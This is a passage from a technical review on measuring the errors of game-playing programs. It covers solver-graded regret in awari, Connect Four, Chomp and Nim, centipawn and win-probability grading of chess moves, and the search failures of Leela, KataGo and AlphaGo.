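The last game shows the difference between measuring mistakes in stones and in results. MARVIN won despite making 13 wrong moves. According to the database scores printed with the game, ten of them reduced its winning margin without giving up the win, and three turned a win into a draw. SOFTWARI made 12 wrong moves, and four of them turned a draw into a loss. So all 25 wrong moves lost stones compared with best play, but only seven changed the result that best play would give. The calculation from the first section confirms that SOFTWARI lost: 0 − 4 + 3 = −1.

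The database also revealed an error in the human commentary. SOFTWARI drew level three times after its sixth move in that game, but the published notes said it stayed at least two stones behind from then on. Anyone can now repeat this kind of check, because *Awari game score database* (Romein, 2024) makes the scores free to download.

### Self-play agents against a solver

MARVIN and SOFTWARI relied on opening books and endgame tables. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* examines agents that learn from self-play in Connect Four and on two Chomp boards. The researchers trained AlphaZero-style agents in three runs per game and had them play 60 full games against themselves. A solver then marked which moves were among the best available. The researchers also tested the agents on positions reached by random legal moves. For comparison, they trained a second version whose policy also learned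 from the solver's answers.

| Game | Training | Moves matching the solver, full games | Games with no miss | Moves matching the solver, random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play only | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 58.9% |
| Connect Four | With solver's answers | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 76.8% |
| Chomp 9×10 | Self-play only | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 50.0% |
| Chomp 9×10 | With solver's answers | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 100% |
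| Chomp 10×11 | Self-play only | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 40.0% |
| Chomp 10×11 | With solver's answers | 100% | 60 of 60 | 82.9% |

These training runs were small, with 14,000 self-play games for Connect Four and 7,000 for each Chomp board, compared with 1.4 million for the previous section's Go experiment with a margin-based reward. The researchers call their agents strong but report no matches against people or other programs. The percentages describe these agents and are poor evidence about DeepMind's AlphaZero or the best current programs.

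The Connect Four figure also includes moves that were not mistakes in the game-theoretic sense. The solver's score rewards faster wins and slower losses, and a move counts as a match only if it achieves the best score. The paper's appendix lists every move of one game by the self-play agent, which had eight misses in 39 moves. In one miss, the second player had a forced win but chose a slower one, and in two others, a player who was already lost chose a move that lost sooner, so none of these three moves changed the result.

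The other five moves changed the game's value. The first player opened near the edge instead of in the centre, which turned a win into a loss, and later turned a draw into a loss. The second player twice turned a win into a draw and once turned a draw into a loss. Each player's regrets total 3, so the first player still won, as it would have with perfect play. Ahmad and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, how often an agent reaches the game's true value when it plays itself. This game would count as a success on that measure, even though it contains five real mistakes.

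In this game, the agent matched the solver on 79% of its moves, but 87% preserved the result. One game is not enough to correct the average over 60, but a move with the best score always preserves the result, so the overall share of moves without regret must be at least 78.5% and is probably higher. Some of the 60 imperfect games may also contain only misses that changed the game's length but not its result.

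Speed doesn't affect the Chomp figures, because a move either leaves a Grundy number of zero or doesn't. The researchers also graded Chomp moves only from winning positions, where a wrong move would give up the win. In Connect Four they graded every move, including some that couldn't be wrong. In one printed game, only one column had room for the last two discs, and in another, all seven columns were equally good on two turns. The 78.5% and the 47.4% therefore don't show how much better the agent was at Connect Four than at Chomp.

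On square Chomp boards, by contrast, the self-play agent's printed games contain no mistakes. Square boards have an easy winning method. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves an L with two equal arms, and then mirrors each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. This is Nim with two equal heaps, and the agent's moves on the 9×9 and 10×10 boards follow it exactly. The method doesn't work on non-square boards, where the arms have different lengths. A perfect game can therefore show little more than that the agent plays one simple strategy.

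### Nim and the limits of practice

Nim seems even easier than Chomp, since a beginner can find every winning move with a pencil. Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, where the heaps held 1, 3, 5 counters and so on. The policy picked winning moves much more often than random choice would on five heaps, but on seven it was barely distinguishable from random, and the value estimates were hardly better than chance.

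In one position, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the two fives cancel and the only winning move takes 7 from the heap of 9. The agent's policy assigned 97.4% probability to taking 8, which loses. After more than four million simulations, the search had tried the winning move in about nine of them (0.00021%).

The difficulty probably comes from the odd-or-even counting in the nim-sum. Adding one counter to a heap can change which player is winning. If one heap is hidden, you can't tell from the others who is winning, whereas part of a Go board usually gives some indication. Zhou and Riis tested this explanation by assigning each heap to one player, which removes the need for such counting. With the same settings, the agent learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. They also replaced the neural network with a lookup table, which roughly doubled the policy's accuracy on five heaps.

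The agents used small networks and 50 to 100 simulations per move in training, and the researchers don't claim that no AlphaZero-style program could master Nim. A later proposal was to show the network several successive positions instead of one. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* tried this on Chomp, and it didn't help. The agent shown several positions had 48.3% matching moves on the 9×10 board and 46.3% on the 10×11 board, compared with 60.9% and 47.4% for the ordinary agent.

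Exact answers need checking too. For the starting position with seven heaps, Zhou and Riis list three winning moves, but one of them, taking 7 counters from the heap of 9, loses. The heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7 cancel, and the remaining 9, 11 and 13 have a nim-sum of 15, so the winning move from the heap of 9 is to take 3 counters, leaving 6. The error doesn't affect the paper's conclusion, because the other two listed moves are correct and the search failed to favour either of them. A reader can find such an error in Nim in a minute, but few could check a table with trillions of entries.

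### An error rate belongs to a set of positions

Zhou and Riis call an agent a champion if it gets the best possible result from the starting position and an expert if it finds the best move in every position. This distinction parallels the one between weak and strong solutions. In a Nim game that starts with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1, an agent can become a champion by memorising the opening move and a few common continuations. To be an expert, it must be able to tell whether the number of remaining heaps is odd or even, whichever heaps are left.

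The Chomp agent trained with the solver's answers made no errors in 60 full games on the 10×11 board, but it missed a winning move in 6 of 35 random positions. A player who starts with the right move never reaches most of those positions, so training on full games offers little practice in them. The full games show how the agent does against familiar play, while the random positions suggest how it might do after an opponent has led it into unfamiliar ones.

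Small random samples also leave considerable uncertainty. The self-play agent matched the solver in 33 of 56 random Connect Four positions, or 59%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

Easy positions can lower an agent's error rate without the agent playing any better. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 20% of the positions where a mistake is possible. If half the test positions have no wrong moves, its measured error rate falls to 10%. Two agents can be compared fairly only if they face the same positions, or at least sets with the same share of positions where a mistake is possible.

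### When a slow win becomes a draw

Chess tablebases differ in how they measure the fastest win. Some count the moves to checkmate. The new eight-piece tables count the moves to checkmate or to a capture or promotion that keeps the win. The Syzygy tables, the standard set for seven pieces, do the same but include any pawn move that keeps the win, not only promotions. A player who follows one kind of table will often choose moves that another ranks as slower, but these moves all have zero regret because they keep the win.

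Syzygy uses its measure because of the fifty-move rule, which allows a player to claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Under this rule, a move that would otherwise only delay a win can be a mistake, because it can allow a draw. If the count stands at 15 and White can force a winning capture in 30 moves, White has time to win. But if White makes a careless move after which the capture takes another 40, the count will reach 50 first and Black can claim a draw.

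In one seven-piece position, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves, or 517 moves by each side, before White makes a winning capture, according to revoof. A solver that ignores the fifty-move rule scores this position as a win, but under the rule it is a draw.

Repetition causes a similar problem. A player can shuffle a piece back and forth between won positions, making only moves that the table lists as preserving the win, until the game ends in a draw by repetition. The win is lost even though no move has any regret, because the table leaves out the history of the game. If each position included how often it had occurred, one of the shuffling moves would count as giving up the win. Positions can't repeat in Connect Four, where every move fills one of 42 squares.

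### Equal moves that are not equally hard to answer

Two moves with the same exact value can differ in how hard they are for the opponent to answer. Suppose White has two moves that both draw with perfect play. Every Black reply to the first move draws, but only one reply to the second does, and the rest lose. A tablebase gives both moves zero regret, but most players would prefer the second.

The only good reply in a position can be hard to identify. In an endgame from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, Black could draw only with the bishop move 66...Bh1. Analysts needed about thirty years to establish this convincingly, according to Lichess, and the new eight-piece tables confirm it.

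Tablebases contain some information about difficulty. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), who used them to grade Leela, sorted positions by a measure they call decision depth. In a won position, this is the number of moves to checkmate. In a drawn position where some moves lose, it is the number of moves to checkmate after the losing move that delays it longest. A blunder that loses in three moves is easy to see, while one that loses in sixty may look harmless. Decision depth doesn't take the opponent into account, so estimating how likely a particular opponent is to make a mistake requires a model of that opponent, such as the Maia networks in the previous section.

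### How far the results carry over

Even awari has far fewer positions than chess or Go. Ahmad and colleagues estimate about 10⁵⁰ positions for chess and 10¹⁷⁰ for Go, while the awari database has fewer than 10¹². In chess, going from seven pieces to eight multiplies the number of positions by almost a hundred.

Solvable games are also unrepresentative, because they are either small or, like Nim, governed by an unusual mathematical structure. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* warns against extending its results beyond the two games it covers. An agent with a 20% error rate in Connect Four could have a higher or lower one in Go.

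Awari shows that, before a game is solved, experts can be wrong about which moves are mistakes. Players expected that after the usual first move, F4, only the reply f4 would avoid losing. Romein and Bal found that two other replies, b4 and e4, also draw, and that some openings believed to be draws lose. Nobody could have proved these beliefs wrong before the game was solved in 2002.

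## Checking moves with a stronger search

When no exact solver is available, analysts usually check a move with a stronger program, or with the same program given more time. This takes seconds and works in any position, so chess websites grade their users' moves this way. The grade is an estimate, and in tests on solved positions, even programs that play far better than any human grade some moves wrongly.

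### From a score to a label

Chess engines score a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. To grade a move, the engine scores the position with its own preferred move and again with the move that the player chose. The difference is the centipawn loss:

loss = max(0, E_best − E_played)

Both scores are from the point of view of the player who moved. *VAM* (2026), a paper on training language models to play chess, takes the first score from the position before the move and the second from the position after it. The loss is the regret calculated with the engine's estimates instead of exact values.

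Estimated regret can be negative, even though real regret can't, because the two scores being compared come from separate searches. *Zugwise* (2026), which describes a system for reading handwritten chess scoresheets, sets negative losses to zero because a search restricted to one move sometimes returns a higher score than the unrestricted search. This biases the average loss upward. Suppose a player always picks a best move, so that any difference between the two scores is noise, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 20 centipawns. With negative values set to zero, the player would appear to lose an average of 20/√(2π), or about 8, centipawns per move.

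A forced checkmate has no natural value in pawns. *VAM* counts it as 1,000 centipawns and caps other scores. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark in which language models play chess, also counts a mate as 1,000 but describes no cap on ordinary scores. Under that rule as written, a position scored at +1,500 ranks above a forced mate, so a player who finds a forced mate from that position appears to lose 500 centipawns.

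Lost centipawns, like lost points in Go, matter less to a player who is far ahead. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a study of chess commentary by language models, therefore warns against setting a fixed threshold in centipawns. Analysts often convert each score into a chance of winning before subtracting one from the other. Lichess labels a drop of 10 to 20 percentage points an inaccuracy, 20 to 30 a mistake, and more than 30 a blunder.

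A curve of the same form as the earlier one for Go shows what the conversion does:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−E/s))

where E is the score in centipawns and s sets how large an advantage has to be before it usually wins. The values of s below are only illustrations. In every row the player loses 300 centipawns:

| Score before | Score after | s | Chance before | Chance after | Points lost | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
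| 0 | −300 | 250 | 50.0% | 23.1% | 26.9 | Mistake |
| +800 | +500 | 250 | 96.1% | 88.1% | 8.0 | Good |
| 0 | −300 | 150 | 50.0% | 11.9% | 38.1 | Blunder |
| +800 | +500 | 150 | 99.5% | 96.6% | 3.0 | Good |

The right curve depends on who is playing, since strong players convert an advantage into a win more reliably. Some systems therefore adjust the curve to the players' ratings. Lichess based its curve on games between users rated around 2300. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, a post on the site, argues that this curve understates grandmasters' chances in slow games, and tries to fit a better one to about 4,500 recent tournament games. With a steeper curve, the same move in a level position can count as a blunder instead of a mistake, as in the table.

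The boundaries between labels are conventions too. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), the paper that introduced the Maia networks, defines a blunder as any drop of 10 points or more, which is the threshold for an inaccuracy on Lichess. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) uses 400 centipawns and states that no clearly defined threshold exists. An engine's blunder label is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold and the curve.

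### Alpha-beta and Monte Carlo tree search

Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess engine, uses alpha-beta search, like the Connect Four solvers in the previous section. It can rarely follow a line to the end of the game, so it scores the positions it reaches with a small neural network and works backward from those scores.

Stockfish also saves time in ways that could affect its evaluation of a move. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, by Sadmine, Husna and Müller, mentions forward pruning and reductions, which skip lines that look unpromising or search them less deeply, without proof that they are bad. A search to depth 20 (20 half-moves) therefore doesn't examine every line of that length, and it can miss a strong move that looks terrible at first.

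Leela and the Go program KataGo use Monte Carlo tree search. In each position s that a simulation passes through, the program follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

- Q(s,a) is the average of the value estimates from earlier simulations that went through this move. Unlike the exact Q*(s,a), it is an average of guesses.
- P(s,a) is the probability that the policy gives the move before any search.
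- N(s) is the number of simulations that have already chosen a move in this position, and N(s,a) is the number that chose this particular one.
- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

The second part of the sum shrinks each time the search picks the move and grows slowly while it picks others. The search therefore returns to a neglected move eventually, but this may take a very long time if the move's P is tiny. When the simulations run out, the program normally plays the move with the most visits.

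The averaging that Kierulf blamed for AlphaGo's hopeless threats also makes this kind of search slow to react to a refutation. Suppose a move averages 0.3 after 1,000 simulations and the next-best move averages 0.1. The search then finds a reply that wins for the opponent. Even if every further simulation through the move follows that reply and scores −1, the search needs 182 more of them to bring the average below 0.1. In alpha-beta search, the move's score drops as soon as the search establishes the refutation.

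Haque (2021) explains in a thesis on Leela that an older version of the selection rule always finds the best move if given unlimited simulations. With few simulations, it may not, either because the averages are still inaccurate or because the search has missed the strongest reply somewhere in the tree.

### Leela's errors in simple endgames

The cleanest way to test a judge of moves is to run it on positions where the correct answer is known. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, ran Leela 0.27 on three- and four-piece chess endings, using every position in which at least one legal move would change the result. They compared a strong network from 2021 with an early one that had received only 60 updates after starting from random play. A move that kept a win counted as correct even if it made the win slower.

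| Ending | Positions | Weak network alone | Weak network, 400 simulations | Strong network alone | Strong network, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and pawn against king and pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
| King and queen against king and rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| King and rook against king and rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |

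In the pawn ending, the strong network alone made a mistake in about one in 227 positions, and with 400 simulations in about one in 11,000. With 1,600 simulations, the error rate in won positions fell by another factor of seven. The network mattered as much as the search, since in the same ending the strong network alone made half as many mistakes as the weak one with 400 simulations.

These counts also show how well the search would detect its own network's mistakes. The search chose wrongly in 423 positions, so it repeated at most 423 of the network's 20,884 mistakes. In the other 98% or so, it would have preferred a move that keeps the result. This is good evidence for the method, but only in four-piece positions. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that the Leela research also found five-piece endings far too difficult for the strongest network, even with deep search.

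In a few positions the search replaced a correct move with a wrong one. Haque and colleagues examine one in detail, where the pawn move d4 wins and the king move Kb3 only draws. The policy gave d4 a slightly higher probability, 35.6% against 34.8%, but the value estimate was 0.105 after d4 and 0.146 after Kb3. The correct values are 1 and 0, so the estimate was roughly right for the draw but far too low for the win.

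The selection rule shows why a small preference for the right move didn't help. Ignore the other legal moves, set c to 2, and suppose that each of the two moves has had one simulation. Then

d4: 0.105 + 2 × 0.356 × √2 / 2 = 0.61

Kb3: 0.146 + 2 × 0.348 × √2 / 2 = 0.64

The next simulation goes to Kb3. The exploration term for Kb3 then falls and the search tries d4, so it keeps returning to both moves. But Kb3 gets more visits as long as the average for d4 stays lower. Leela chose Kb3 at every budget up to 1,600 simulations.

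At around 1,500 simulations, the sum for d4 became consistently higher and the search began to visit it more. At 2,200, its average rose sharply because the tree had become deep enough to confirm the win. Leela played d4 only from 2,700 onward, presumably because its visit count took time to catch up. An analyst who stopped at 1,600 simulations would have marked the winning move as slightly inferior.

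Another position took much longer. Two king moves, Kd3 and Kd5, both won, but the network and the search chose Kc3, which draws. The network had given Kc3 a value of 0.91 and Kd3 0.85. Kc3's average value stayed ahead for 6,000 simulations, and the search settled on a winning move only at about 12,000.

According to Haque and colleagues, a small search tends to do harm where the value estimates are poor, but a deep search eventually repaired the damage in every case they analysed. The evidence from Go is less encouraging about whether an analyst can always settle a disputed move by searching longer.

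### Go puzzles that more search did not solve

Exact solvers for Go exist only for small boards and special positions. Husna and Müller used 22 endgame problems from Berlekamp and Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go*. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. The remaining fights are in separate parts of the board. In an adapted version of the problems, safe stones clearly separate the fights, so a solver can analyse each one on its own and combine the results.

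The researchers also let the solver play perfect games from some of these problems and collected the positions along the way. Those positions were easier, because many had several winning moves and the fights shrank as play went on. They tested KataGo 1.12.4, with a small network and a much stronger one, and averaged five runs because its choices varied. These are the strong network's success rates:

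| Positions | Number | Without search | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Adapted problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |

Husna and Müller then doubled the budget ten times, up to 102,400 visits. The small network improved steadily but reached only about 60% on the two hard sets, so a thousand times more search did not make up for the weaker network. With the strong network, the success rate first rose and then fell. The size of the drop is imprecise, because one problem out of 22 is worth 4.5 percentage points and the results fluctuated. Still, a reliable judge of these positions should not get worse with a larger budget, and Husna and Müller suspect that KataGo often found a correct move by chance.

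In problem C.3, only the move K1 wins. Different searches suggested J13, E5 and F11, which all lose, and KataGo never settled on K1, even in runs of more than 200,000 visits. J13 faded despite its high initial policy probability, while F11, which started with a low one, received almost all the visits after the first 25,600. K1 rose for a while and then fell back.

KataGo estimated White's chance of winning at below 40% for every move, in a position where White can force a win. It would have rated the winning move, K1, poorly and F11 as the best move. More simulations didn't help because each one ended in an estimate from the same network, and those estimates were wrong throughout this part of the tree.

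KataGo made the opposite error in the adapted version of C.11, where four moves win. It started choosing one of them, P9, after 1,600 visits, but switched to the losing move C5 in longer searches. The estimated winning chances of the losing moves stayed high. Husna and Müller suggest treating similar estimates for winning and losing moves as a warning that the program is misjudging the position, because the estimates should approach 100% for winning moves and 0% for losing ones. An analyst without a solver can't tell which moves are winning, but can still notice when every candidate stays at, say, 35%.

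These puzzles are unusually hard for KataGo because half a point decides the result. Many of its errors involved long corridors of territory with almost equal values, where it often chose a simple capture worth slightly less. In matches against the solver starting from the easier perfect-game positions, it kept the win 90.8% of the time with 500 visits.

### Plaskett's puzzle

Two strong programs can disagree about a position with too many pieces for the endgame tables. One example is Plaskett's puzzle, a chess study with thirteen pieces in which White wins by starting with a knight check, Nf6+. In *Chess AI* (2021), Stockfish 14 solved the puzzle, but Leela had not found the solution after searching 60 million nodes, or positions in the search tree. Leela found the mate once the researchers played the first move for it.

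So Leela could evaluate the later positions well enough to reach the right answer. Its difficulty was probably with the first move. If the policy gives a move a low probability and the first few simulations go badly, the selection rule sends almost all the remaining simulations to other moves, and the search never goes deep enough to reveal why the move works.

Leela's sixty million nodes would be a small search for Stockfish. In February 2020, a forum user ran a modified version of Stockfish on the puzzle, and it had the knight check as its first choice after 24 seconds and 2.38 billion nodes, about 40 times Leela's total (MikeB, 2020, *Plaskett's Chess Puzzle Solved in ~15 minutes*). Leela spends much more computation on each node, so node counts aren't a fair way to compare the engines. Leela may have failed because of how it searches, because it searched too little, or both.

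The result is also five years old. According to Stockfish's announcement of version 17, that version analyzes positions at least six times as fast as version 14 at roughly the same quality, and two more major versions have followed. Leela has changed as well, so its failure in 2021 doesn't prove that a current version would fail.

Newer engines still fail to search some positions deeply enough. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) used reinforcement learning to produce puzzles and lists several in which Stockfish often needs a long search to find the best line. The paper suggests that this is because the many pieces on the board multiply the lines to examine. A quick check of such a position can reject the right move even with the strongest engine available.

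### Engines that learned from each other

If a program's network misjudges a position, a larger search with the same network may repeat the error, as KataGo did in C.3. This could also happen in the positions where trained adversaries beat KataGo. The obvious solution is to check the move with a different engine, which for Leela is usually Stockfish. Stockfish searches differently and has a much smaller network.

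Stockfish and Leela are less independent than they look. The developers trained Stockfish 14's network on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish itself, according to the release announcement. For version 19, released in 2026, they used hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network, according to that version's announcement. If Leela misjudges some type of position, Stockfish's network may well have learned the same misjudgement. Stockfish's search may still correct it, but agreement between the two engines is weaker evidence than agreement between independent engines would be.

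Stockfish and Leela make different errors despite their shared training. Sadmine and colleagues compared Stockfish 15.1 and Leela 0.29.0 on endings with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish gave away 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela gave away 1.32% and 1.07%. The results differed greatly between endings. When a rook had to beat a pawn, Stockfish gave away 3.56% of won positions and Leela 1.17%. When a queen and rook had to beat a pawn, the figures were 0.26% and 1.14%.

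The researchers set both engines to a rating of 2850 and switched off the search, so those percentages don't describe either engine at full strength. With 400 nodes of search in four of the endings, both made far fewer mistakes and the gap between them narrowed. The comparison still supports checking moves with a second engine, since each did well in some endings where the other was weak.

The answers used to test an engine can also depend on that engine. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a study of teams of AlphaZero players trained to play differently, tested several engines on sets of chess puzzles. Stockfish scored well on two of the sets, which the researchers found unsurprising because Stockfish had been used to verify the solutions. The engines did worse on three harder sets. Crystal, a program derived from Stockfish, came first on two of these and tied with Stockfish 15 on the third. So even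 a modified version of the same engine can be worth consulting, although it does not replace an engine with different training.

### Differences too small to trust

An engine can score the same position differently from one search to the next. A programmer in the forum thread *Calculating accuracy* complained that Stockfish's evaluations were inconsistent even at a fixed depth of 26, and that running an unchanged script twice gave different results. This is one user's experience, but Haque also found that Leela's choices could vary between runs with the default number of threads, or parallel processes, and restricted it to one. If repeated searches score a move anywhere from +15 to +40 centipawns, a 10-centipawn lead for another move in one search doesn't show that the other move is better.

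Consistency doesn't make a small difference meaningful either, since both moves may win. When *Hallucinations on the Board* tests whether commentary agrees with the engine, it leaves out the 60 of its 325 positions where the move falls in the inaccuracy range. According to the paper, human annotators often disagree with the engine about such moves, frequently for sound practical reasons.

Average losses can hide wide variation. Sadmine and colleagues looked at four-piece positions in which one engine moved correctly and the other threw away the win or draw. The average centipawn loss was −408 (standard deviation 1,739) when Leela made the mistake and +282 (standard deviation 1,476) when Stockfish did. Each mistake changed the result, so each had a regret of at least 1. But the estimated losses varied so widely that the averages are almost useless for judging any one move, and a negative average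 loss makes no sense as a measure of regret.

The averaging method also affects the result. If a player loses 100 centipawns per move in a 20-move game and 20 per move in an 80-move game, averaging the two games gives 60, but averaging all 100 moves gives 36. *VAM* reports both averages. It also counts repeated illegal moves as a forfeit, so a game in which the model never made a valid move can receive the worst possible average.

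Language models still make enough large errors for a fairly quick engine check to be useful. *LLM CHESS* grades their moves with Stockfish 17, searching to depth 20 on a single thread, and applies the Lichess thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 percentage points. A drop of more than 30 points is well above the usual noise, so most of its blunder labels are probably right. A bad grade from the same check would be weak evidence against a surprising move by Leela, which might have searched deeper than Stockfish did.

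*ChessArena* (2025), another test of language models, avoids thresholds by ranking the legal moves. Stockfish estimates the chance of winning after each move, and the three best count as "top moves". This is simple, but a move's rank doesn't measure its regret. The second and third moves on the list are mistakes if only one move saves the game, and if ten moves win, seven of them are left off the list even though they are not mistakes.

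### Giving the disputed move its own search

When an engine rejects a surprising move, the most useful next step is to make it search the move properly. An ordinary search may have dropped the move early or given it only a handful of simulations. A fairer comparison goes like this:

1. Play the disputed move on the board and search the resulting position with the full budget.
2. Go back, play the engine's preferred move, and search that position with the same budget.
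3. Repeat both searches several times and compare the gap between the moves with the variation between runs.
4. Increase both budgets by a large factor and see whether the order changes.
5. Do the same with an engine that has a different search and, if possible, different training.

The second step uses equal budgets because if only the disputed move gets a deeper search, the difference in scores may come from the depth. An engine can also score many moves in one search. For example, *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* has Stockfish rank the top 20 moves at depth 18. That makes the scores easier to compare, but it divides the search effort among 20 moves, most of which are not in dispute.

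One doubling of the search budget is not enough for the fourth step. In the winning d4 position, Leela chose the same wrong move at 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. In C.11, KataGo went from a wrong move to the right one and back to a wrong one as the search grew. An answer that stays the same over a wide range of budgets is better evidence than an answer from a single large search, although KataGo's preference for F11 in C.3 was also stable once it had formed.

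Some results of the forced search are stronger evidence than others. If the engine finds a forced mate after the disputed move, as Leela did in Plaskett's puzzle, this proves that the move wins, and anyone can check the opponent's replies. If the line reaches an ending with seven pieces or fewer, a tablebase can confirm its value. But if the engine finds nothing, the move may still be good. For example, forcing K1 in the Go puzzle would direct every simulation to the winning move, but the network that misjudged the position would still supply the estimates.

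## Using the agent's own value estimates

Programs like AlphaGo, Leela and KataGo estimate the value of every position they evaluate, and comparing the estimates before and after a surprising move seems the easiest way to judge it. If the estimated chance of winning is 90% both times, the move was presumably fine. This is not an independent check, because the program used the same estimates to choose the move, and what the estimates predict depends on how the program learned them.

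### What the estimate predicts

AlphaZero's training procedure pairs every position in a self-play game with the final result z, which is +1, 0 or −1 for a win, draw or loss by the player to move, and adjusts the network's estimates v to reduce the average of (z − v)². Suppose a position came up in ten games, and the player to move won seven and lost three. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is the average result, 0.4. If draws are impossible, v = 2P − 1, where P is the probability of winning, so an estimate of 0.4 corresponds to a 70% chance of winning. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) explains that KataGo also learns to predict who will win its self-play games.

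A well-trained estimate of this kind predicts the average result if two copies of the agent play on. By the accounting identity from the first section, it equals V* only if the two sides' later mistakes cancel on average. For example, White may be able to win a chess ending only with a difficult manoeuvre. If the copies find the manoeuvre in 60% of games and draw the rest, a perfectly trained network correctly predicts an average result of 0.6 for White, but the game-theoretic value is 1. Similarly, if a drawn position is hard for Black to defend, the network's estimate will favour White. In Go with a half-point in the komi, every position is either won or lost under perfect play, so an estimate of 70% can't be a game-theoretic value.

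Boige and colleagues compared AlphaZero with a method that learns from the estimates of successor positions. It is called approximate value iteration, or AVI, and its training target for a position s is

y(s) = the largest −V(s′) among the legal moves, where s′ is the position after the move

If a move ends the game, the game's actual result replaces −V(s′). The target uses the recursion for V* with estimates on the right-hand side. Suppose three moves lead to positions that the network rates −0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 for the opponent. They are worth 0.2, −0.1 and −0.5 to the player, so the target is the highest of these, 0.2. If the player blunders ten moves later and loses, AlphaZero's target for the same position is −1, while the AVI target stays at 0.2.

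If this rule were applied to every position in a complete table, it would produce exact values after at most as many rounds as the longest game has moves. A neural network trained on a sample of positions has no such guarantee, because any error in a successor's estimated value carries over into the training target. In Connect Four and Hex, the sample came from self-play in which the agent made a random move 30% of the time. AVI is designed to estimate values under perfect play, but its estimates can still be wrong for positions that this self-play rarely reaches.

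### Why the chosen move always looks right

Let Q̂(s,a) be the agent's own rating of move a. If the agent always plays the move with the highest rating, then its estimated regret is

largest Q̂(s,a) − Q̂(s, move played) = 0

If a program always plays the move it rates highest, the difference between its highest rating and its rating of the move it played is always zero. A perfect player would score zero on every move, and so would a program that rated moves with random numbers. Defending a surprising move on the grounds that the program rated it highest is therefore circular, since that only restates why the program played it.

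Programs that use Monte Carlo tree search are a partial exception, because they play the most visited move, which need not have the highest average value. When the two moves differ, it may only mean that the search stopped too early, as in Leela's d4 position from the previous section.

The agent's readings later in the game provide some independent evidence. If the ratings were exact, the agent's own highest-rated moves would give nothing away, and the opponent's moves could only help the agent. The reading could never fall. A fall therefore proves that at least one reading was wrong as a game-theoretic value, but not which one. Suppose an agent makes a surprising move with a reading of 0.4, and four turns later the reading drops to −0.8. There are several possible explanations:

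- The position was already lost before the surprising move, and the earlier readings were too high.
- The surprising move was the mistake, and the readings after it were too high until the drop.
- One of the agent's later moves was the mistake.
- The agent made no mistake, and the low reading is the wrong one.

A value estimate can fall during a game even if it was an accurate prediction of self-play results. A player with a 70% chance of winning loses three games in ten, and the estimate must fall at some point in each of those losses. If the estimates are accurate, at least nine in ten of the games in which the estimate drops to 10% or lower must end in a loss. Since only 30% of games continued from a 70% estimate are lost, such a drop can happen in at most 0.3/0.9, or a third, of them. From 99%, it can happen in at most about 1% of games. A single drop from 70% is therefore unremarkable,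 but if drops from 99% are frequent, the estimates are poor predictions for the games in question.

The same program can also revise a rating through later analysis, without anyone continuing the game. KataGo's opening books are collections of analysed openings on the 9×9 board. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), the latest edition has about 70% more data than the previous one, and most lines rated as draws have stayed draws. The evaluations of many inferior moves have shifted closer to 0% or 100%. Other evaluations have changed much more since the 2024 edition, often for moves that had looked close to a draw.

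### AlphaGo's 79th move

AlphaGo's only loss to Lee Sedol, in the fourth game of their 2016 match, is the best-known case of an agent's value estimate falling late. AlphaGo lost after Lee played move 78, a wedge between its stones that, according to Google, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing.

During the game, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, tweeted that AlphaGo had become confused on move 87. 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo* quotes his correction that the mistake was on move 79 and that AlphaGo "only came to that realization" around move 87. WGBH's *After Three Losses Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) also reports that he placed the mistake at move 79. Hassabis explained that "realization" referred to the value network's output, which was around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87.

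Hassabis first placed the problem at move 87, where AlphaGo's value estimate fell, then corrected this to move 79. The fall alone can't have identified move 79, because it would have looked the same if AlphaGo had gone wrong at move 81 or 85, or if Lee's wedge had already won the game. In that last case, AlphaGo was lost before move 79, so the move had zero regret.

Which of AlphaGo's estimates were too high therefore depends on whether it had a good reply to the wedge. If it did, the position before move 79 was a win, so the 70% estimate was too low, and the estimates that were too high came after the move. If it didn't, the 70% estimate was already too high.

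DeepMind's later answer is known mainly secondhand. Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers, gave a talk at Leiden University in June 2016. According to wineandgolover's post *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, Huang said that the problem was fixed and that AlphaGo now found the correct response in the same position. The poster had not attended the talk and was asking for slides or a transcript. Huang also said the error occurred because the policy network had not guided the search to the right continuation.

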